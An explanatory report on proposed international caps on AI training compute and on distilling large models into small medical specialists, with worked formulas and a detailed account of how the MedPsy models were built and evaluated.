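# Distilling frontier AI models into scientific and medical specialists that fit under a training compute cap

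## Compute caps and the case for distilled specialists

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Proponents mostly fear that AI much more capable than today's could escape human control, and they want to stop developers from building it before anyone knows how to do so safely. Larger models also tend to be more useful, so a cap means giving up some benefits, which critics and supporters alike often describe in terms of medicine and science. A common answer is that both fields could manage well with distilled specialists, which are small models, each good at one field, that developers train on the output of large general models.

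A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The totals run to more than twenty digits, so people write them as powers of ten, where each step up in the exponent means ten times as much compute.

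Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI with present methods. According to their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Together, the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25, and by 2025 about 30 models had passed that mark, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement.

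### Why cap computation, and why ask about medicine

MIRI's researchers would rather limit what models can do than how much compute goes into training them, but nobody can tell what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for using training compute as a proxy. Training compute tracks ability reasonably well, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it by monitoring chips. The chips are scarce, with one company, ASML, making the machines that etch the most advanced ones and another, TSMC, fabricating most of them.

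Training compute is only a loose proxy for capability, as MIRI concedes. A model trained on better data with better algorithms often outperforms one trained with more compute. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match one that takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. Distilled specialists rely on this looseness, since a strong model's output can be unusually good training data for a weaker one.

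Medicine and science come up often in debates about compute caps because the promised benefits of advanced AI are largest there and the harm from delay is easiest to picture. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who argues for a cap, reports that those pursuing superintelligence often cite curing all diseases and reversing ageing, and he responds to that argument. The same concern has led some treaty drafters to include medical exemptions.

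### The main proposals

Under MIRI's draft, the most detailed, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a limit Scher and colleagues call the Strict Threshold. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance, hand over the training code and data for inspection, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would cover post-training, any training done after a model's first large training run.

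These numbers are deliberately below the frontier. Several well-known models of 2025 had already exceeded the Strict Threshold, and MIRI estimates that a training run at that threshold would cost around a million dollars. MIRI describes the threshold as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts, and it expects governments to revise the number.

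Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, had proposed the same upper limit two years earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The treaty's "Moratorium Threshold" starts at 10^24 FLOP. Its lower "Danger Threshold" starts at 10^21 FLOP, and developers who exceed it must follow safety regulations. The signatories would review the upper threshold at least once a year, expecting to have to lower it as algorithms improve.

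Aguirre sets his cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, which no model had reached when he wrote in March 2025. He would also bar any AI system from running at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

| Proposal | Oversight or reporting starts at | Ban starts at | Larger models that already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | May stay in use |
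| Miotti | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Possession and use banned |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP per second | None when he wrote |

How much medicine needs distilled specialists depends on the cap. Under a cap of 10^27, every general model of early 2025 would have been legal to train, and hospitals and laboratories could have kept using the best of them directly, so distilled specialists would be a convenience. Under a cap of 10^24, they become closer to a necessity, at least for anyone who wants a newly trained model with abilities near the frontier. The case for specialists therefore applies mostly to low caps. The terms "above-cap" and "below-cap" also depend on which cap is meant, since DeepSeek-V3 is above MIRI's cap but below Aguirre's.

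Newer proposals in 2026 have moved towards limits on how companies divide up their computing power. MIRI repeated its thresholds unchanged in May, but the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, has concentrated on this approach. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that American companies might have to spend, for instance, at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety work that they publish. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping research on making models more capable at 15%. They estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement, by a year. They consider a year too short, and say governments should use it to put something more durable in place. The candidates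 they name are MIRI's agreement and the slow, public scaling-up recommended in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, under which superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Limits on shares of computing power do not set a maximum size for any single model, so there is no threshold that a specialist must stay under. What small models can do for medicine therefore matters most for proposals like MIRI's and Miotti's, which do limit individual models.

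### Existing models, exemptions and permitted research in the MIRI draft

Three provisions of the MIRI draft soften its effect on medicine and science, and each opens a different route to a useful medical model.

The draft allows existing models of any size to stay in use, and companies can keep serving the versions of ChatGPT and similar products that exist when it takes effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from using these models, but they think inspectors could stop people from changing them substantially. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model from before the agreement as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP. For DeepSeek-V3, that limit is about 3% of the compute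 used in the original run, and sixteen H100 chips would take about ten weeks to reach it. A developer could do a good deal of medical fine-tuning within the limit, though a run above 10^22 FLOP would still need approval.

Miotti's treaty offers no such protection. It prohibits the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above its threshold. On a plain reading, this would take the large general models away from doctors, researchers, and anyone hoping to use them to train smaller ones. Two treaties with the same compute threshold can therefore affect medicine very differently.

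The MIRI draft also lets the technical body that administers the agreement exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's director-general considers safe. An exemption can allow a supervised training run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China could each veto an exemption. A sister draft, published alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains nearly the same clause in its *Article IV*, but requires a two-thirds majority of the treaty's executive council for an exemption.

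It is unclear how much medicine could rely on these exemptions, since neither draft requires anyone to grant one. A narrow model that reads scans seems an easy case. A model that can reason about any disease, read the research literature and plan experiments would need much of the general ability that the cap is meant to hold back, and an exemption broad enough to allow it might also allow many other things. This is one reason it matters whether specialist models can do the work without an exemption.

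Finally, the draft bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on particular applications is "permitted and encouraged" so long as it does not advance general ability, and Scher and colleagues list medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling among their examples. The boundary will not always be clear. A better method for distilling a large model's medical knowledge into a small one might work just as well for its knowledge of programming, and the officials who enforce the research rules would have to decide whether it counts as advancing general ability.

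### Teacher, student, backbone and specialist

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. For example, a large general model might write out ten thousand clinical cases with its step-by-step working on each, and a much smaller model might train on them until it produces similar working on cases it has not seen. The student needs only the teacher's output, not its size or weights, so a company that sells access to its model may not know that a customer is using it as a teacher.

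Developers usually build the student from a general model that someone has already trained, called the backbone, and post-train it in the field they care about. The result is a specialist, a model trained to do well in one field, though a medical specialist built on a general backbone may still write competent computer code. Whether a specialist falls below a legal cap can depend on whether the rules count the backbone's training compute, or the teacher's. Aguirre, for one, counts both.

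Some specialist models are trained without a large general model as a teacher. One is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Aguirre puts its training compute at one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, which would be somewhere above 10^20 FLOP and well under even MIRI's monitoring threshold. Any of the proposed caps would leave room for such programs, which supports those who say that a cap would be tolerable for science. The harder cases are tasks for which researchers have come to rely on general language models, such as weighing a patient's history against the literature or suggesting what a puzzling result might mean. Distilled specialists are the proposed substitute for general models in these tasks.

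### The argument in four premises

Put as a chain of reasoning, the case runs as follows.

1. Developers can build a distilled specialist within the cap.
2. The specialist keeps most of the teacher's usefulness in its field.
3. Developers can maintain the specialist without an above-cap teacher that goes on existing, being updated and being open to use.
4. Building the specialist does not defeat the cap's purpose.

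Therefore a cap need cost medicine and science little.

The first premise depends partly on engineering and partly on how compute is counted, because a student may take little compute to train while its teacher took an enormous amount. The second depends on what counts as useful. A student that matches its teacher on a medical licensing exam may still do worse with a real patient whose symptoms don't match any textbook description.

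The third premise combines three questions that can have different answers: whether above-cap teachers still exist, whether people can use them, and whether they are updated. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing above-cap teachers but would end most updates to them. Each would become a frozen teacher, a model that still runs but is not replaced or substantially retrained. Miotti's treaty would remove the teacher altogether, so the argument would depend far more on the third premise. Medicine also changes, so a specialist that is excellent in its first year needs some source of new knowledge by its fifth.

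The fourth premise is in tension with the first two. If a small student model can acquire most of a large model's ability, then training compute is a less reliable predictor of a model's capability. Anyone who argues that a cap has little downside because of specialists has to explain why distillation would not also make the cap ineffective. One possible explanation is that a specialist inherits the general model's medical ability but not whatever makes that model dangerous, but this would need evidence from distillation in practice.

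Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion depends on what the capped world is compared with. The premises are about how a specialist compares with its teacher, which under a low cap is a model from before the cap. Without a cap, teachers would keep improving, so a specialist that matches the best model from the year the cap began could still fall far short of what medicine would have had ten years later. The claim that a cap sacrifices "little" is much easier to defend if it means that doctors and scientists keep what they already have than if it also covers the cures that stronger models might have found.

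### Who holds it and who doubts it

The four-step argument is a reconstruction, but several writers hold views close to its conclusion. Miotti (2023) writes in *Taking control* that a global compute cap would end the race towards dangerous systems while "enabling the vast majority of AI innovation to continue unimpeded". Aguirre writes that if humanity held back from superintelligence, "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's benefit. He thinks medicine already has brilliant researchers and needs powerful tools for them. He also notes that companies already distil large models into smaller, more specialised ones because these are cheaper to run. He imagines a developer with a fixed compute budget spending half of it on general training and half on a narrow range of tasks. He thinks, without offering experimental evidence, that this would produce superhuman skill at those tasks, backed by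 near-human general intelligence.

He does quote an economist in support, Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind. Webb thought that if developers stopped making larger language models at about the size of GPT-4, and only refined and fine-tuned what they had, this would be "enough to power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". He was speaking about the whole economy, which can grow through wider use of existing tools without any new medical discovery. His remark supports the idea that frozen models have plenty of unused value, but it is not evidence about whether distillation can transfer that value to small student models.

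Some of the doubts come from the same people. Aguirre accepts that a cure for all diseases would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost". He argues that even the best medicine is of little use in a world that AI has thrown into war or collapse, and that humanity can always build the stronger systems later. This argument for accepting the delay would hold even if distilled specialists turned out to be poor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", and MIRI warns that a threshold set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table".

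A more pointed doubt concerns the third premise. Lifland and colleagues, who were not writing about medicine, argue that limits on American AI companies would also slow China down, partly because "US companies would have less capable models for Chinese companies to distill from". They count this as an advantage of their plan. If they are right that student models progress more slowly when their teachers do, a hospital's specialist model should also progress more slowly once its teacher has stopped improving.

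## How a large model's output is turned into a specialist

A developer distilling a medical specialist must decide what the teacher model should write and how the student model should train on it. Both choices affect how much access to the teacher the developer needs. Some methods need only a file of saved text, which the developer would still have if a treaty cut off access to the teacher. Other methods need the teacher to keep running until the student finishes training.

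### Explanations, reasoning traces and synthetic problems

The simplest teaching material is an explanation attached to a known answer. Suppose an exam question describes a man who develops a dry cough three weeks after starting lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and asks what his doctor should do. The correct answer is to switch him to losartan. The developer gives the teacher the question and the answer, and the teacher explains that lisinopril slows the breakdown of bradykinin, a substance that can build up and cause a cough, while losartan lowers blood pressure without slowing that breakdown. Explanations can also start from books. In *Small language models learn enhanced reasoning skills from medical textbooks*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) drew chains of reasoning from 18 textbooks and combined them with other medical instruction data, for 441,000 training examples in total.

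To produce a full reasoning trace, the developer withholds the answer key, and the teacher writes out all its working, including dead ends, before it answers. For the same patient, the teacher might start with asthma, note that he does not wheeze, move on to acid reflux, go back to the date the cough began, and then arrive at the lisinopril. The trace shows the student how to reach an answer without being given it first.

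*OctoMed* (Ossowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two student models trained on the same 100,000 examples, one with reasoning traces and the other with only the answers. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, the student trained with traces scored 69.7% and the other scored 32.1%. Training on answers alone did slightly better for classifying medical images (65.5% against 63.3%), which takes fewer reasoning steps.

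With synthetic problems, a model writes the question as well. It might use a web page about kidney disease to write a question asking why a woman with narrowed arteries to both kidneys has much worse kidney function a week after starting lisinopril. The teacher then answers it like any other question. Developers use synthetic problems because exam questions written by people run out quickly, while a model can write millions. The drawback is that no doctor has checked the question or its answer.

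In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google trained small "student" networks on a large network's "soft labels", the probabilities it gave to every possible answer. A label of 90% dog and 9% wolf contains more information than the word "dog". In 2023 Microsoft researchers introduced "explanation tuning" by training a model called Orca on GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek then used about 800,000 samples to train six students of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (weights). The students learned by imitation alone, going through the samples two or three times. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that they did better than small models it had tried to train directly by trial and reward. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that "distillation" once had a narrow technical meaning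 and now covers almost any use of a stronger model's output to train a weaker one.

### Imitating the teacher's text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If c is the context (the question and everything written so far), then S(w | c) is the probability the student assigns to w as the next token, and T(w | c) is the probability the teacher assigns.

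Suppose the trace about the man with the cough has reached "the most likely cause is", and only three words could follow.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|
| lisinopril | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| asthma | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| reflux | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In imitation, which developers call supervised fine-tuning, the student trains to predict the text that the teacher wrote. If that text consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, and c₁ to cₙ are the contexts in which they appear, the quantity to minimise is the next-token loss:

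Loss = −[log S(y₁ | c₁) + log S(y₂ | c₂) + … + log S(yₙ | cₙ)]

If the teacher wrote "lisinopril" and the student gave that word a probability of 0.2, the student's loss at that position is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability, and at 0.7 the loss would fall to about 0.36. Training does this for every position in every trace.

Imitation needs only text from the teacher, so any model that answers questions can technically serve as one. But the terms of service for commercial models generally forbid customers from using the output to build competing language models, though Interconnects reports that companies have largely not enforced this. Companies also try to keep the raw reasoning traces private, and a student model benefits most from those traces.

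### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A written word carries only part of the information that the teacher computed. The text contains "lisinopril" but not the 20% for asthma. To use the rest, a developer can compare the two models' probabilities directly, with a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

Forward KL = sum over every token w of T(w | c) × log[T(w | c) / S(w | c)]

In the example, the divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3), or about 0.58. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The developer adds up the divergence over all positions and trains the student to reduce the total.

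*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) points out that matching the teacher's probabilities by minimising the forward KL is equivalent to imitating text sampled from the teacher. With enough samples, the asthma answers would turn up 20% of the time, but a student trained on the probabilities learns the same thing from less text.

Swapping the two models gives a different measure:

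Reverse KL = sum over every token w of S(w | c) × log[S(w | c) / T(w | c)]

This is about 0.54 in the example. The more important difference between the two versions is in what the student learns. The forward version penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher rates as likely, so the student learns to cover all the teacher's options. A student too small to do this well can spread its probability too thinly. The reverse version penalises a student for giving high probability to anything the teacher rates as unlikely, and it puts little weight on options the student never produces, so the student tends to settle on one good answer. That may not always suit medicine, where a doctor often wants a list of possible diagnoses, but none of these papers tested this on patients' cases.

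The full calculation needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For the Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, that means 151,669 numbers per position. A developer usually needs the teacher's weights to get them. The teacher and student also have to divide text into the same tokens, or the developer needs a way to translate between the two sets of tokens.

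### Discarding traces that end in the wrong answer

Teachers make mistakes, and a student that imitates a teacher's text will learn the mistakes along with everything else. The usual remedy is called rejection sampling. For each question with a known answer y, the teacher writes a trace r and a final answer ŷ, and the developer applies a simple rule:

Score = 1 if ŷ = y, and 0 otherwise

The student trains only on the traces that score 1. This requires an answer key, which for most medical training sets is a letter from A to E. The teacher must also generate more text, because some of it will be discarded.

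Asking the teacher each question several times makes up for the waste, and apparently also helps the student by showing it different routes to the same answer. Ossowski and colleagues had their teacher answer each MedQA training question 16 times and kept at most 1, 4 or 16 of the correct traces. The best score on the MedQA test rose from 75.2% with one trace per question to 85.0% with up to 16. Their full training set has about 8.1 million examples built from only 1.8 million different questions. In *RARE* (2025), the teacher got up to eight attempts at each question and stopped when it was right. The student scored higher than with a single teacher attempt in 14 of 15 comparisons, by as much as seven points.

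A trace can reach the correct letter through faulty reasoning. On a question with five options, a model guessing at random has a 97% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.8^16), and the filter would keep the reasoning behind that lucky guess. Good teachers do far better than chance overall, but on the hardest questions, where right answers are rare, a larger share of the traces it keeps may be lucky. The filter also cannot check answers to questions that have no key, such as how to explain a diagnosis to a frightened patient.

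### Scoring the student's own attempts

All the methods described so far train the student on text that the teacher wrote. When the student works alone, it will sometimes make an early mistake that the teacher would not have made, and then it has to continue from a kind of text that was not in its training data. Errors can then accumulate, especially in long answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions that a beginner gets into.

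On-policy distillation deals with this by training the student on its own attempts. It works as follows.

1. The student writes an answer to a question.
2. The developer runs that answer through the teacher, which yields the probability that the teacher would have given to each token in it.
3. Each token gets a reward.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely. Then the student tries again.

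The reward for a token w in context c is:

Reward = log T(w | c) − log S(w | c)

If the student wrote "asthma" in the example, the reward is log 0.2 − log 0.5, or −0.92. If it wrote "lisinopril", the reward is log 0.7 − log 0.2, or +1.25. The average reward over everything the student might write at that position is minus the reverse KL, so maximising the average reward minimises the reverse KL.

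In on-policy distillation, the teacher must process text the student has just written, and do so repeatedly as the student changes, so a stock of saved teacher answers is not enough. The teacher only has to read this text, which takes a large model much less time than writing it. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes three versions, which compare the models on the whole vocabulary, on the student's few most likely tokens, or only on the token the student generated. The second is a common compromise, and *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) used the top 16 tokens.

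On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods on a student of 8 billion parameters that had already imitated a teacher. The student started at 55.0% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and 55.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Reinforcement learning raised the scores to 67.6% and 61.3% in 17,920 GPU hours (a GPU is the type of chip that runs such models). On-policy distillation raised them to 74.4% and 63.3% in 1,800 GPU hours. It also increased the share of AIME problems that the student could solve at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left this share unchanged. This suggests that the student learned solutions from the teacher that it would not have found by trial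 and error.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, repeated the experiment with a similar student and raised its AIME score from 60% to 70% using about 77,000 questions. It estimated that plain imitation would have needed about two million questions and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The two-million figure is extrapolated beyond the data, so these estimates are less certain than the improvement in score. Both experiments mostly concerned mathematics, and neither was medical.

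In one of the company's examples, a small student model got a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, treated it as arithmetic, and gave a number instead of noticing that the ice would melt. The teacher's probabilities heavily penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but hardly penalised the wrong final answer because it followed naturally from them. A mistaken diagnosis could likewise escape a penalty if an earlier misstep made it predictable. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes a variant in which the teacher also receives the correct solution, so that its probabilities reflect how the student should have answered.

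A student can also have several teachers. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which a program sends each question to the teacher for the question's field. According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, public reports on the Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 models suggest a broad shift towards on-policy training or closely related methods.

| Method | What the developer needs from the teacher |
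|---|---|
| Imitation | Saved text, preferably with the full working |
| Imitation with filtering | Saved text, usually several attempts per question, plus an answer key from elsewhere |
| Matching probabilities on the teacher's text | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, which the developer can save |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for the student's latest attempts, for as long as training lasts |

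### MedPsy from start to finish

*MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of how to build a medical specialist model. The team works at Tether AI Research, part of the cryptocurrency company Tether, and has released two models that anyone can download. They have 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, and both can run on a phone.

The team built the larger model on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a general reasoning model it chose after comparing several of that size. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba had already trained the original Qwen3 models of 4 and 1.7 billion parameters on the output of its larger models, first by imitation and then by on-policy distillation. The teacher for the medical training was Baichuan-M3, an open-weight medical model with 235 billion parameters from another Chinese company, Baichuan.

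Most of the training questions were synthetic. About 8.1 million covered biology and medicine and came from Genesis III, a public collection of model-written questions. The team produced another 2.1 million from health-related web pages using a different medical model, Fleming-R1, which has 32 billion parameters. For each page, the team instructed Fleming-R1 to write four multiple-choice questions that used the page only as inspiration and made sense without it. The team kept the questions and options, and had Baichuan-M3 write a new answer to each question, with its reasoning. The student was trained on these answers, so it could pick up Baichuan-M3's errors as well as its knowledge.

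Training then went through four stages.

In the first stage, the student trained by imitation on all 10.2 million examples to gain broad medical coverage. In the second, it trained the same way on about 139,000 questions from the training portions of three public exam collections, MedMCQA, MedQA and AfriMedQA. Baichuan-M3 wrote these answers too.

The third stage was reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The student made 16 attempts at each question, and a program gave each attempt a reward:

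- 1.0 for a correct answer with reasoning
- 0.5 for a correct answer without reasoning
- 0.1 for a wrong answer with reasoning
- 0 for anything else

An attempt longer than 2,048 tokens lost part of its reward, with the deduction rising steadily to a full point at 4,096 tokens. The training program then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

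If 4 of the 16 attempts were right and the other 12 were wrong but reasoned, and none was too long, the average reward would be 0.325. The correct attempts would have an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much any single update can change their probabilities. The program skipped questions where all 16 attempts earned the same reward, because there was nothing to learn from comparing them.

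This stage used about 16,000 questions that the student could already answer at least some of the time. For the fourth stage, the team tested the student again and collected the questions it failed in all five attempts. They added half as many questions that it could answer, for a total of 2,439, and repeated the reinforcement learning on this harder set.

The larger student's scores show the effect of each stage. "Closed-ended" is the average score on seven multiple-choice tests, of which MedXpertQA is the hardest. HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, for which 262 doctors wrote criteria describing what a good reply should contain. A grading model, here CompassJudger, checks the replies against those criteria.

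| | Closed-ended average | HealthBench | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 63.1 | 63 | 16.7 |
| After broad imitation | 67.9 | 74 | 26.2 |
| After focused imitation | 69.3 | 74 | 28.7 |
| After first reinforcement learning | 68.9 | 74 | 25.5 |
| Finished student | 70.5 | 74 | 30.6 |
| Teacher (Baichuan-M3) | 74.8 | 77 | 40.9 |

Imitation accounted for about 6.2 of the 7.4 points that the student gained on closed-ended tests and all 11 points it gained on HealthBench. Reinforcement learning on the easier questions slightly lowered the closed-ended average, but training on the harder set then raised it by more than it had fallen. When the team replaced the harder set with a random one of the same size, the student scored five points lower on MedXpertQA. Reinforcement learning also made the student's answers much shorter, which was one of the team's aims. The finished model averaged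 909 tokens per answer, compared with 2,953 for the backbone.

The team also tried reinforcement learning on the backbone without imitation first. On a quicker set of three tests, this version peaked at 55.9%, compared with 62.3% for the student that had gone through both rounds of imitation and the first round of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added about 1.7 points to each, but the version without imitation started much lower. For a model of this size, then, most of the medical improvement came from the teacher's text.

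The main run took about 8,250 H100 chip-hours. Running the large models to generate the training data took about 8,000 of those, or 97%, at a little under three seconds of one chip's time per example. Imitation took another 100 and reinforcement learning 150. Failed runs, side experiments and testing brought the whole project to about 30,000 chip-hours. These figures exclude the compute used to train Baichuan-M3 and Qwen3 themselves, which a cap like Aguirre's would also count.

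### The share of the gap closed

Raw scores do not show how much of the teacher's advantage reached the student. A score of 70.5 would be impressive from a backbone that began at 40 and disappointing from one that began at 70. A simple measure takes the starting point into account:

Share of the gap closed = (student − backbone) / (teacher − backbone)

On the closed-ended average, the backbone scored 63.10, the student 70.54 and the teacher 74.83. The student therefore gained 7.44 of the 11.73 points separating the backbone from the teacher, closing about 63% of the gap. It closed about 79% of the gap on HealthBench (11 / 14) and about 57% on MedXpertQA (13.92 / 24.22). The smaller MedPsy model closed about 51% of its closed-ended gap, which was twice as wide because its backbone was weaker.

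The 79% figure depends partly on the choice of grader. When Vitabile and colleagues had two other models grade the HealthBench replies, the student still closed about 69% of the gap under either one.

The student closed more of the gap on the three tests that supplied training questions for the second round of imitation: 75% on MedQA, 69% on MedMCQA and 71% on AfriMedQA. The team took no training set from MMLU-Health, MMLU-Pro Health or MedXpertQA, where the student closed 53%, 32% and 57%. The seventh test, PubMedQA, has no gap to close because the backbone already scored slightly higher than the teacher. Six tests are too few to be sure of the cause, but some of the 63% closed on the closed-ended average seems to come from practice with a particular style of question. Leakage seems to be a smaller problem. The team found 157 test questions that overlapped with the training data, about 1%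 of the total, and removing them lowered the student's average by only 0.18 points.

The measure also depends on its starting point. It counts all gains made after the backbone as the teacher's, including those from two rounds of reinforcement learning that relied on an answer key. It doesn't count what the backbone had already gained from Alibaba's larger models. The team also chose both the backbone and the teacher partly by their scores on these same tests, so other tests might give somewhat different shares.

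The recipe does not seem to depend on a particular base model. The team also applied all four stages to DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its closed-ended average rose from 28.4 to 52.2 and its HealthBench score from 7 to 58.

### Changing the teacher

The team had considered Baichuan-M3, Fleming-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as teachers. Baichuan-M3 led on the closed-ended average by only about two points, with 74.8 against 72.7 for GPT-OSS and 72.6 for Fleming-R1. Its lead on HealthBench was larger, with 77 against 70 and 67.

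To test whether the difference would carry over to a student model, the team trained three copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 170,000 questions, changing only the source of the answers.

| Source of the answers | Closed-ended average | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fleming-R1 | 63.4 | 59.5 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 63.0 | 71.0 |
| Both, mixed | 63.4 | 60.0 |

The closed-ended averages differ by at most 0.41 points between teachers, while the HealthBench scores differ by 11.5. The closed-ended gap may be small because the students trained on too few examples, not because the teacher hardly matters for exam knowledge. If the students started from the same backbone as MedPsy, which scored 63.1 before any medical training, then 170,000 examples barely changed their exam scores, whichever teacher wrote them. The full run used about 60 times as many examples, and a difference between teachers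 might have appeared there.

The result is clearer for open-ended replies, where the student taught by Baichuan-M3 picked up much of its teacher's advantage within 170,000 examples. The student taught by both models did about as badly as the one taught only by Fleming-R1, perhaps because the two teachers' styles of answering conflicted. A developer who chose among the three students by exam score alone would have picked the one taught only by Fleming-R1 and given up 11.5 points on HealthBench.

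## What counts as below the cap

MedPsy can run on a phone, but its training compute is several times over MIRI's limit by some counts and far below any limit designed for frontier models by others. A cap applies to the arithmetic done in training, which depends on the amount of training text as well as the size of the model. Whether the argument's first premise holds, that developers can build a specialist within the cap, also depends on how much of the computation behind the specialist's backbone and teacher the law counts.

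### Parameters and compute

Researchers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A trained model generating text needs only the first two.

Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. For a 4-billion-parameter model like the one behind MedPsy, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Google trained its Gemma 3 models on far fewer tokens. The 4-billion-parameter version used 4 trillion, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

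The figures below are estimates from the same formula.

| Possible backbone | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Below 10^24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion (of 30) | 36 trillion | 6.5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 | Narrowly |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 12 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 | Narrowly |
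| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion (of 235) | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | No |

The two models with 4 billion parameters differ ninefold in training compute. Qwen3-4B used as much compute as Gemma 3 12B, which has three times the parameters but trained on a third of the text. Qwen3-30B-A3B is below the cap even though the smaller Qwen3-8B is above it, because Qwen3-30B-A3B is a "mixture of experts", which uses only a tenth of its parameters for any one token.

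A cap of 10^24 allows an 8-billion-parameter model trained on up to about 21 trillion tokens, or a 4-billion-parameter model trained on up to about 42 trillion. But training on more text probably improves a model. *QVAC MedPsy*, Tether Data's web report on its models, compares possible starting models before any medical training. The version of Qwen3-4B that Tether chose averaged 63.1 on the closed-ended medical tests, and Gemma 3 4B averaged 42.6. The two models differ in more than compute, since the Qwen model had also learned to reason at length before answering.

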